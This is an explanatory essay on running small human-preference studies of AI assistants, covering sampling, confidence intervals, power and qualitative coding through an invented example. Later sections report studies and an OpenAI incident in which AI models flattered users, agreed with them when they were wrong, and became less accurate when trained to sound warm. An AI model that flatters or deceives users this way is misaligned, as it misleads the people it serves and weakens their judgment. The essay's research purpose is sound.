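However, the comparison was uneven. The comment boxes were optional and open-ended, while the interviewers asked eleven prepared questions, including how participants had judged honesty and what they disliked about the method. Specific written questions might have narrowed the gap, and the increase in comments after the redesign supports this. A short interview is still worth the time in a study with few participants, because the researcher can ask what someone meant by "better".

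The researchers coded the interviews using main categories they had set in advance, including usability, study design and the two broad criteria, and developed some of the subcategories inductively from what participants said. This suited their question about the difficulties participants had with each method, but it also meant that a category such as "usability" was certain to appear in the results. They report no measure of agreement between coders.

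Their published list has 34 codes, such as "hover interaction", "study length" and "confusion". Nearly all describe the experience of taking part rather than what made one text better than another. The researchers also don't report which reasons went with which picks, so readers can't tell from the coding whether the 27-word Luminous answer won because it was short, because it kept to the passage or for some other reason.

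## What a small sample can establish

The 72 sets in the invented study come from only twelve people and concern only 24 answers. A researcher has to consider separately how many participants there are, how many questions they see and how many answers each assistant gives to each question.

Recruiting more participants gives a more precise measure of what people think of the answers they read, but it does not show how an assistant does on other questions or how much its answers to the same question vary. Popp and colleagues recommended 285 participants for comparing four models, but all of them would have judged answers to a single question. If an assistant garbles one answer in 20, there is a 74 per cent chance that six answers will all be sound, however many people read them.

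### Why the picks are not independent

If A's answer about the coat contains an obvious mistake, all twelve participants see the same mistake. Their worst picks show convincingly that this answer is bad, but as evidence about A's other answers they count for little more than a single pick. Similarly, a participant who dislikes long answers brings that dislike to all six questions. Statisticians call such groups of related judgments clusters and measure their effect on precision with a formula:

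design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between judgments in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce this number if the clusters are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in LLM judges, had 8,387 observations on 63 test items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within items was only 0.066, but the observations were as informative as about 870 independent ones.

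Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how reusing templates to generate school maths problems affects the reliability of a language model's score. When the score came from 100 problems with 100 different templates, it typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one selection of problems to the next. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Intervals that ignored the templates were no wider with ten templates than with 100, so with ten they contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time instead of the intended 95.

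### How certain is A's lead over C?

A leads C on quality by an average of 0.39 per set. To calculate how precise this lead is, the researcher gives each set a value from 2 (A best, C worst) to −2 (the reverse). Twelve sets scored 2 and three scored −2. The values have a standard deviation of 1.13, and dividing this by the square root of 72, the number of sets, gives a standard error of 0.13. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of 0.39, from 0.12 to 0.66. If researchers repeated a study many times, 95 per cent of such intervals should contain the true value, provided the sets are independent.

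The researcher can instead add up the values for each question. Across the twelve participants, A's net lead over C is 14, 11, 8, 3, −2 and −6. Dividing each by twelve gives leads from 1.17 to −0.50, and their mean of 0.39 has a standard error of 0.26. With only six values, the interval extends 2.57 standard errors in each direction, from −0.29 to 1.07.

The same calculation works for participants. Suppose their individual net leads for A are 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and −2. The three intervals support different claims:

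| What the researcher treats as the sample | 95% interval | What the interval is about |
|---|---|---|
| 72 sets | 0.12 to 0.66 | New people and new questions, but only if every set had involved a different person and a different question |
| 12 participants | 0.14 to 0.63 | What similar people would think of these same 24 answers |
| 6 questions | −0.29 to 1.07 | How A would compare with C on other questions like these, with the same participants |

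The study therefore gives good evidence that people like these participants prefer A's answers to these six questions, but it doesn't establish that A gives better household advice than C. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and on the wider range of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider range. Psychologists have long had the same problem with the words and pictures they show people. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that analyses seldom allow for the choice of such materials, despite numerous warnings.

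The six leads also vary more than chance would explain. If A's true lead were the same on every question, the net figures would typically fall within about 3.5 of their average, 4.7. The highest and lowest are roughly three times that far from the average. Without the first question, A's overall lead would fall from 0.39 to 0.23. The researcher should therefore publish all six figures and look for how the two questions on which C did better differ from the rest.

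Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, considers the variation between items more important than the average. In one experiment he reanalysed, students chose partners for a task from photographs. They chose Black partners about equally often in expansive and constricted poses (23 and 22 per cent), but they chose one man 47 per cent of the time in one pose and 13 per cent in the other. Simonsohn argues that five to ten carefully chosen items can be more than enough in many experiments, where others recommend dozens or hundreds. However, his aim is to find out whether an effect has the cause researchers think it has. That is different from predicting how an assistant will do on other questions, for which six questions are too few unless the assistants differ greatly.

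### Allowing for people and questions together

Resampling, also called the bootstrap, is one way to allow for variation among both participants and questions. A computer draws twelve participants and six questions at random from those in the study. It can draw the same participant or question more than once and leave others out. It then calculates A's lead for this combination and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

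Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* why a random draw of raters should keep each person's judgments together. They used data from 123 people who had judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and simulated comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one. When each simulated rater judged every conversation, one comparison had a p-value of 0.045. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. When the computer drew raters separately for each conversation, the p-value fell to 0.019, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

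Resampling can't add variety that a study lacks. Qiu tested intervals made by resampling the software projects that programming tasks came from. With two projects, the intervals contained the true score 53 per cent of the time, and with one project they never did. In the invented study, resampling the six questions would give an interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9, which is too narrow.

A mixed model is a regression that estimates A's average lead and how much that lead varies between questions and between participants. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), in which clinicians rated answers about diabetes, used such models because ratings of the same answer, or by the same clinician, tend to be alike. In the invented study, participants differ no more than chance would produce, so a mixed model would give practically the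 same interval as the six questions do. But its estimate of the variation would be rough because it would also come from only six questions. Qiu solves this by estimating the variation from earlier evaluations, which brought the coverage of the intervals for the maths scores back to between 93 and 98 per cent.

The best solution is to use more questions, which need not mean more work for participants. The current interval runs from −0.29 to 1.07. If the variation stays the same, using 1,200 participants instead of twelve would only narrow it to about −0.22 to 0.99. Spreading the original 72 sets over 24 questions, with three participants judging each question, would narrow it to about 0.04 to 0.73, and each participant would still judge six sets. But three people per question are too few to show whether opinion on a particular answer is divided.

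### Error bars below a hundred questions

The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and found that the standard intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time. Resampling also performed poorly. When questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate at every sample size.

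Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a simple percentage. Standard software can calculate it. If all twelve participants find an answer acceptable, the usual formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 76 to 100 per cent.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15. This cutoff is partly a practical choice, and the simulations behind it used ordinary scores instead of best-worst picks. Still, the invented study has only six questions, and six numbers are too few to check whether leads follow the bell-shaped distribution used to calculate the interval from −0.29 to 1.07. That interval is therefore only a rough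 indication of how little the study reveals about other questions.

### Power and inflated effects

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size, usually by producing a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero. If A's true lead over C is 0.39 and varies between questions as it did in the example, a study with twelve participants and six questions would detect it only about 22 per cent of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80 per cent would take about 24 questions if all twelve participants judged every question (288 sets), or about 37 if three people judged each one (111 sets). A real calculation should use the smallest lead that matters instead of 0.39, as Liu and Yamamoto advise.

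Low power also makes statistically significant results misleading. With a standard error of 0.26, A's lead has to reach about 0.68 to be significant. If the true lead is 0.39, a typical study that finds a significant lead will overstate it by at least 70 per cent. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will overestimate how much better A is, even if every calculation is correct.

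Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, calculated that at 80 per cent power, significant results overstate the true effect by 12 per cent on average. The exaggeration becomes a problem below 50 per cent power, and below 10 per cent a significant result has a real risk of pointing in the wrong direction. Large studies can have these problems too. One survey of 2,972 people found that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first. Other research suggests that the true difference is well under one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from that survey would have a 19 per cent chance of pointing in the wrong direction and would overstate the difference about eightfold.

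Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since said he would not use these calculations in practice, although the original article recommended them before and after data collection. The calculations depend on a guess about the true effect, so they are more useful as a warning than for correcting a particular result.

Low power is a common problem in human evaluations. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined rating experiments from a 2019 conference on language technology and found that 69 per cent used 100 items or fewer. Its simulations allowed for differences between raters and between items. With the most common design, three raters and 100 items, studies could usually detect a difference only if it was at least a fifth of the rating scale.

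### The cost of many comparisons

Comparing the six pairs of assistants on three criteria gives 18 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5 per cent level would give a 60 per cent chance of at least one false positive. The comparisons overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. Comparing how often each code applies to each assistant can easily add dozens more comparisons.

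The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by 18. This would make the interval for the six questions about twice as wide. Arawjo considers it too strict when all comparisons use the same items and recommends methods that take the overlap into account. The one that performed best needs at least 30 items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a mixed model to test first whether the language models differ at all. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, calculate intervals that are valid for a whole ranking at once. Their method assumes independent samples, but twelve people's judgements of the same six questions aren't independent.

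In a small study, it is better to choose one or two comparisons in advance, such as A against C on quality, and to present the rest as suggestions for later research. A follow-up should use new questions as well as new people, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends. If it reused the six questions, any peculiarity in them that favoured A would favour A again.

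### The chance of hearing a reason

Explanations also come from a sample of people. Eight of the twelve participants called A cold. If the twelve were a random sample of users, the Wilson interval for the share who would say so is 39 to 86 per cent. That range includes shares below half, so the sample doesn't establish that most users find A cold.

Finding out that a reason exists takes far fewer people than measuring how common it is. If a share p of users hold a reason and always mention it, the probability that at least one of n participants will do so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

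| Share of users who hold the reason | 5 participants | 12 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.93 | over 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.79 |

Twelve people will probably mention every common reason but miss about half of the reasons that only one user in 20 holds. A rare reason can still be important, for example if a blind user can't follow an answer that relies on a table. The tabulated probabilities are also correct only if everyone who holds a reason writes it down. If only half do, the probability that at least one of twelve participants gives a reason falls from 0.93 to 0.72 for a common reason and from 0.46 to 0.26 for one held by one user in 20. Some reasons also come up only with certain questions. If none of the six questions is about medicine, nobody will complain about missing warnings on side effects, however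 many people take part.

### When new explanations add no new codes

Qualitative researchers often collect data until saturation, the point at which new material adds no new codes or themes. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* reports that, in fairly similar groups, most themes appear within 12 interviews and saturation comes at around 12 to 20. But participants in a best-worst study write a sentence or two at a time, and nobody asks them what they meant. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* cites advice that researchers need fewer participants when each one provides more usable material, so 12 participants who write short comments may produce fewer codes than 12 interviews would.

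*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* suggests that studies may need more people if they rely heavily on inductive coding or ask loosely structured questions. It also argues that researchers can reasonably stop near saturation, because each further interview adds less.

van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, used simulations to study how many sources researchers need to observe every code at least once. The number depended more on how likely each code was to appear than on how many codes existed. This fits the table above, since the rare reasons are the ones that take a long time to find. Choosing people who were likely to add something new was much more efficient than choosing at random. A researcher could apply this by recruiting both experts and beginners, or people who use a screen reader. But the share of such a deliberately varied group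 who call A cold is not an estimate of the share of all users.

To check for saturation, the researcher can record how many new codes each participant adds. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) presents a method for doing this during or after data collection. If the first ten participants produce 20 codes and the last two add only one more, new codes are becoming rare. This is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because a reason held by 5 per cent of users has about a 90 per cent chance of not being mentioned by either of the last two participants.

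*Saturation in qualitative research* points out that researchers define saturation in different ways, or not at all, although many treat it as a requirement for good research. The number of codes also depends on the coder. A researcher who merges "cold", "talks down" and "too chatty" into "bad tone" will reach saturation sooner without having learned more. One alternative is information power, the idea that a study needs fewer participants if its aim is narrow, its participants are well suited to that aim and they provide rich material. This is a sensible way to plan, but it doesn't give a specific sample size. A small study can report how many new codes the last few participants added and which kinds of users and questions it left out.

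### What small studies do well

Small studies are good at finding faults. If one participant notices that an answer recommends washing a wool coat in boiling water, anyone can check the answer, and confirming that the advice is bad doesn't require more participants. The study can't show how often the assistant makes such mistakes, but the developers can start looking for the cause.

Small samples are also useful for developing criteria before a larger study. In the Fraunhofer study, confusion over honesty affected nine of 20 participants. A problem that common has a 95 per cent chance of affecting at least one of the first five people tested. A researcher can therefore try out definitions on five people, ask them what they took each one to mean, revise the wording and try it on five more.

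Small studies can detect very large differences. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) calculates that 38 items are enough to detect that people prefer one option 70 per cent of the time rather than 50. Detecting a preference of 60 per cent takes about four times as many, and both figures assume independent judgments. With only a few questions, the researcher can count how many each assistant wins. If neither A nor C were better in general, the chance of one assistant winning all six questions would be 2 in 64, or about 3 per cent. With five questions, it would be just over 6 per cent, so even a unanimous result would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold. After a Bonferroni correction for 18 comparisons, there would have to be at least ten questions, all won by the same assistant.

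## Whether the preferred answer is the better answer

In the invented study, A came first on quality, which the researcher had defined as correct, complete and relevant information. But the twelve participants only read the answers. Most of them have probably never removed wax from wool, and they had nothing to check the advice against, so their picks show which answer seemed most correct to them.

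Suppose A's answer about the coat recommends an iron hot enough to scorch the wool. If nobody noticed the mistake, half of participants would pick the answer as best because it is clear and well organised. If a fifth of participants notice and pick another answer, its share falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent, still well above the 25 per cent expected from random picks. Half of participants would have to notice for the share to fall to 25 per cent. Recruiting more people with the same knowledge would make the 40 per cent more precise, but it would not make the advice correct.

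Jung and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that voters on large sites such as LMArena also mostly reward answers that seem helpful, and that their votes are only a weak check on factual correctness. How misleading people's picks are depends on whether the qualities that attract them to an answer tend to accompany accuracy or errors.

### Confident wording, length and errors people can't see

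In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge AI answers they cannot check. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Many of the questions came from school and professional exams, on which non-specialists do little better than guessing. The models, all now outdated, were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain.

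When participants saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were correct. The models' internal probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did. In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths, worded with low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. The wording also affected people's confidence.

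When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of answers to the model's internal confidence, participants became better at recognising which answers were right, so relying on confident wording can be reasonable. But in a best-worst study, one assistant may sound certain about everything while another admits doubt where doubt is appropriate. Participants who treat certainty as a sign of knowledge will then favour the wrong assistant. Steyvers and colleagues measured belief in one answer at a time, so they did not test how often this would determine the choice among four answers.

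Style does not always matter this much. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two sets of decisions, one based on census data and one on student data. The type of explanation made no substantial difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The subject mattered more, since the match was better for the census decisions than for the student ones.

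Researchers can't solve the problem by asking participants how sure they are and dropping the doubtful picks. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true using AI explanations, retrieved texts or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. The time they took was also only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.10).

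### Warm wording and warm models

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a warm manner makes people accept wrong answers. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. For example, it might name a mosquito as the single man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths, when the correct answer was a tigress from Champawat. About half of the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

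When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose its answer (odds ratio 2.05, p = .030), though the uncertainty is large (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.1 to 3.9). The estimate was almost the same when the chatbot was right (odds ratio 1.93, p = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because the one for right answers was not significant, but the data fit a general tendency to agree with a warm chatbot better than a particular tendency to accept its errors.

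Warmth had no significant effect on whether participants checked the answers or how many questions they got right. Each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The contrast between the chatbots was also mild, because participants rated even the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Overall, the study is modest evidence that a friendly manner can make an error more persuasive.

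A warm manner may also come with more errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' rates. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for general knowledge. It was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

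Training on the same replies in a cold style did not have this effect. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the training process itself probably did not cause the problem. The warm models gave shorter answers, but allowing for length reduced the average increase in error rate only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Simply instructing models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect. The models are no longer current, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training, so the problem may be avoidable.

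This is still a serious risk for A's developers. People find A cold, so the obvious response is to train it to be warmer. If that raised its error rate by 7.4 points, there would be a 63 per cent chance that none of its six answers in a follow-up study would contain an additional error, and participants might miss one that did appear. The follow-up could easily show better tone and unchanged quality even though A had become less accurate.

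### Flattery

Warmth concerns how an answer sounds, while flattery can consist of telling people that they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments on conflicts between people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were at fault. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. These are the differences that flattery made:

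| | Imagined conflict, reply style varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in both the first imagined conflict and the live chat, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so asking an assistant to sound neutral would probably not undo the effect of agreeing with everything.

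The imagined conflicts came from Reddit posts. Other users had judged the writers to be in the wrong, so the flattering replies contradicted a consensus. Participants in the live chat discussed their own conflicts, for which there was no such consensus, and some of them may have been right not to apologise. The live chat therefore shows that flattery changed people's opinions of themselves, but not that their new opinions were mistaken.

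Participants in a best-worst study usually judge answers to someone else's question, but the results for the imagined conflicts suggest that this doesn't fully protect them from flattery. Seeing four answers together may help more, because a flattering answer would look suspicious beside three that recommend apologising. Cheng and colleagues showed each person only one kind of reply, so their experiments did not test this.

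OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. It believes that these ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably made this behaviour worse. However, it had changed several things at once and gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

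Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

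A few vague remarks from experts were a better warning here than many positive ratings from users. But the case is well known because the update failed, and testers may have had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well. In a small study, a comment like "it agrees with everything" is a good reason to run a specific test. The researcher could ask each assistant about the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and see whether it tells both people they are right.

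### When people do reward accuracy

People don't always prefer the more pleasing answer. For *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,200 answers to 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question had two answers by Reddit users and two by ChatGPT. Three people marked each answer for factual accuracy, amount of information, formality and overall acceptability.

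Kamoda and colleagues then used a regression to predict acceptability from the other three marks, and accuracy was clearly the best predictor. On a scale from 0 to 3, a completely inaccurate answer scored 2.05 points lower than a completely accurate one. Having too much or too little information lowered the score by 0.74 points, and being too formal or too casual lowered it by 0.34. For answers not used to fit the regression, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ratings.

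The main reason may be that these raters could check the facts. Kamoda and colleagues gave them ten relevant web pages for each question, and selected workers who had passed several qualification rounds. The answers also contained many errors, with average accuracy marks of 1.8 out of 3 for the Reddit users and 2.5 for ChatGPT, whose answers dated from May 2023. Current assistants make fewer mistakes, so accuracy would probably be a weaker predictor for their answers. The same people gave all four marks, so a halo effect is possible.

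In the 50 longest explanations of which answer they preferred, raters mentioned the amount of information most often, ahead of accuracy. The regression put the two in the opposite order. If its weights are right, a researcher who had only counted codes would have ranked them wrongly.

### What users are entitled to decide

When researchers study tone, they mostly want to know how participants judge it. If people find A's answer about the dead dog cold, no expert can correct them by pointing out that it contains a sentence of sympathy. Participants can still be unrepresentative, disagree with one another, or mistake agreement for kindness. But they can't all miss a fact about the tone in the way they could all miss a dangerous temperature.

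Ease of use is partly like tone, because only the reader can say whether an answer was tiring to read. It is also partly like quality, because readers can misunderstand instructions and confidently do the wrong thing. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment with 24 search tasks in which people felt more successful with a chatbot than with a search engine, although they performed no better.

To judge quality, it seems natural to ask experts instead of ordinary users. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, recruited 161 people who said they worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling, personal training and human resources. Each person rated and ranked answers to two of 50 Reddit posts from people struggling with self-discipline. The answers to each post were the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment and responses from GPT-4o and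 GPT-5, and participants didn't know which was which.

Both models did better than the Reddit comments. GPT-4o got slightly higher ratings than GPT-5 on almost every measure, but the two ranked about equally for overall effectiveness. When participants ranked the answers by long-term benefit, GPT-4o ranked higher than GPT-5, though not significantly, and both models' lead over Reddit grew. Participants often recognised the AI answers as AI-written but still preferred them.

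Kumar and colleagues call these participants experts but admit the term may not technically apply. A teacher or a recruiter knows how to give advice, but does not necessarily know which plan will get a stranger to stop putting off work. Nobody followed up with the people who had asked for help, so the ratings of "long-term benefit" were also opinions. The study had no group of ordinary users judging the same answers, so it can't show whether experts judge differently. The closest comparison is with the votes on Reddit, and participants agreed with those, rating the top-voted comment above the other one on every measure.

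A second study suggests that length may sway such experts too. Forty-nine similar participants judged revised versions of the top Reddit comments and of GPT-4o's answers to 25 posts. When a language model revised the Reddit comments on its own, their average length rose from 113 to 317 words, and these versions ranked first for overall effectiveness. When it followed suggestions from participants in the first study, the comments stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. The longer versions may well have contained more useful advice, but the design can't separate the effect of better advice from the effect of length. The wording of the question also affected which version ranked first. For long-term benefit, it was GPT-4o's answers as revised by a language model on its own.

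Experts are most useful when they know something that settles the question. A textile conservator knows what heat does to wool and can reject an answer that nearly all participants would prefer. An expert's judgment adds less on questions about grief or self-discipline, where experts themselves disagree. The researcher should choose experts on the subject of each question and have at least two of them judge the same answers to see how much they agree.

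### Does seeing four answers together help?

Comparing answers side by side can expose errors. If three answers say to let the wax harden before scraping and the fourth says to pour boiling water on the coat, even a participant who knows nothing about wool has reason to suspect an error. But if three assistants make the same mistake, the correct answer looks odd. Differences in length and layout are also more noticeable side by side.

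Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested this with LLM judges. The judges either scored two answers separately or compared them directly. For 319 tricky pairs, one answer looked good but failed to follow the instructions. Another 1,131 pairs were ordinary. The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with people about which answer was better:

| Judge | Tricky pairs, separately | Tricky pairs, together | Ordinary pairs, separately | Ordinary pairs, together |
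|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Direct comparison made the judges easier to fool with tricky pairs but better at judging ordinary ones. The loss on tricky pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and only 2 for GPT-4o, so it may have disappeared in the much stronger models available now. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong decision, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer but still chose it.

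When GPT-3.5 judged each answer separately before comparing them, its result on tricky pairs rose from 36 to 54 per cent, but GPT-4o's result barely changed. Participants in a best-worst study could similarly note any doubtful claims in each answer before making their picks.

We don't know whether people have the same weakness. Jeong and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by looking at only a few features, but their own work did not test people. A researcher could test this by planting an error in one of four answers. One group would see all four together and pick the best and worst, while another would see and rate them one at a time. If the second group gave the flawed answer the lowest rating more often than the first group picked it as the worst, the side-by-side display would be making the error harder to notice.

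### Checking facts separately

The most useful addition to a small study is a fact-check that does not depend on the picks. Before anyone sees the results, two people who know the subject can check each of the 24 answers against reliable sources, without knowing which assistant wrote it. They list every error and omission and note which ones could do harm. The researcher then reports this list alongside the best-worst scores, without combining the two.

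Suppose the checkers find a serious error in two of A's six answers. Participants saw those two in 24 sets and picked them as best on quality 11 times (46 per cent). They saw A's four sound answers in 48 sets and picked them 19 times (40 per cent). The errors evidently didn't stop many people from choosing those answers, so A's lead on quality is not evidence that A is accurate. Two answers are too few to conclude that people generally overlook such errors.

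The researcher must also decide whether to show participants the fact-check result. If participants see it before making their picks, the scores show how they weigh a known error against clarity and completeness. Otherwise, the scores show which answer people would probably trust in everyday use. A report should make clear which of these the study measured.

A sensible division of work for the three criteria would be:

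| Criterion | Who judges | What to check besides opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | People who know the subject | Errors and omissions, compared with reliable sources |
| Usability | The intended users | Whether users can carry out the steps |
| Tone | The intended users | Whether the assistant also agrees with users who are wrong |

### Measuring what people do

Practical advice should ultimately be judged by what happens when people use it. Yazan and colleagues recorded whether participants ended up with the right answer, whether they agreed with the chatbot and whether they looked elsewhere. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. A wrong answer does less harm to people who check it, provided they find a better one. In this experiment, consulting another AI source predicted more correct answers, but opening ordinary web pages did not.

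For the coat, the researcher could give each participant a piece of wool with candle wax on it, an iron and one of the four answers. Someone who doesn't know which answer the participant used would judge whether the wax is gone and the wool undamaged. This tests quality and usability together, since even perfect advice fails if people can't follow it. It also takes many more participants than collecting picks. If one answer leads to success 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, the researcher needs about 80 people per answer for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It therefore makes sense to test only two answers, such as the one participants liked best and the one the experts considered most accurate.

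An easier way to test usability is to hide the answer after participants have read it and ask them to list the steps in order. For advice about a quarrel, Cheng and colleagues had participants who imagined a conflict write a message to the other person, which is closer to real behaviour than a rating. A researcher could also ask people a week later whether they apologised and how it went.

Some records of behaviour are poor measures of benefit. Companies can easily count how often users come back, and OpenAI promised after the withdrawal to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the flattering model, which had made them less willing to repair their relationships.
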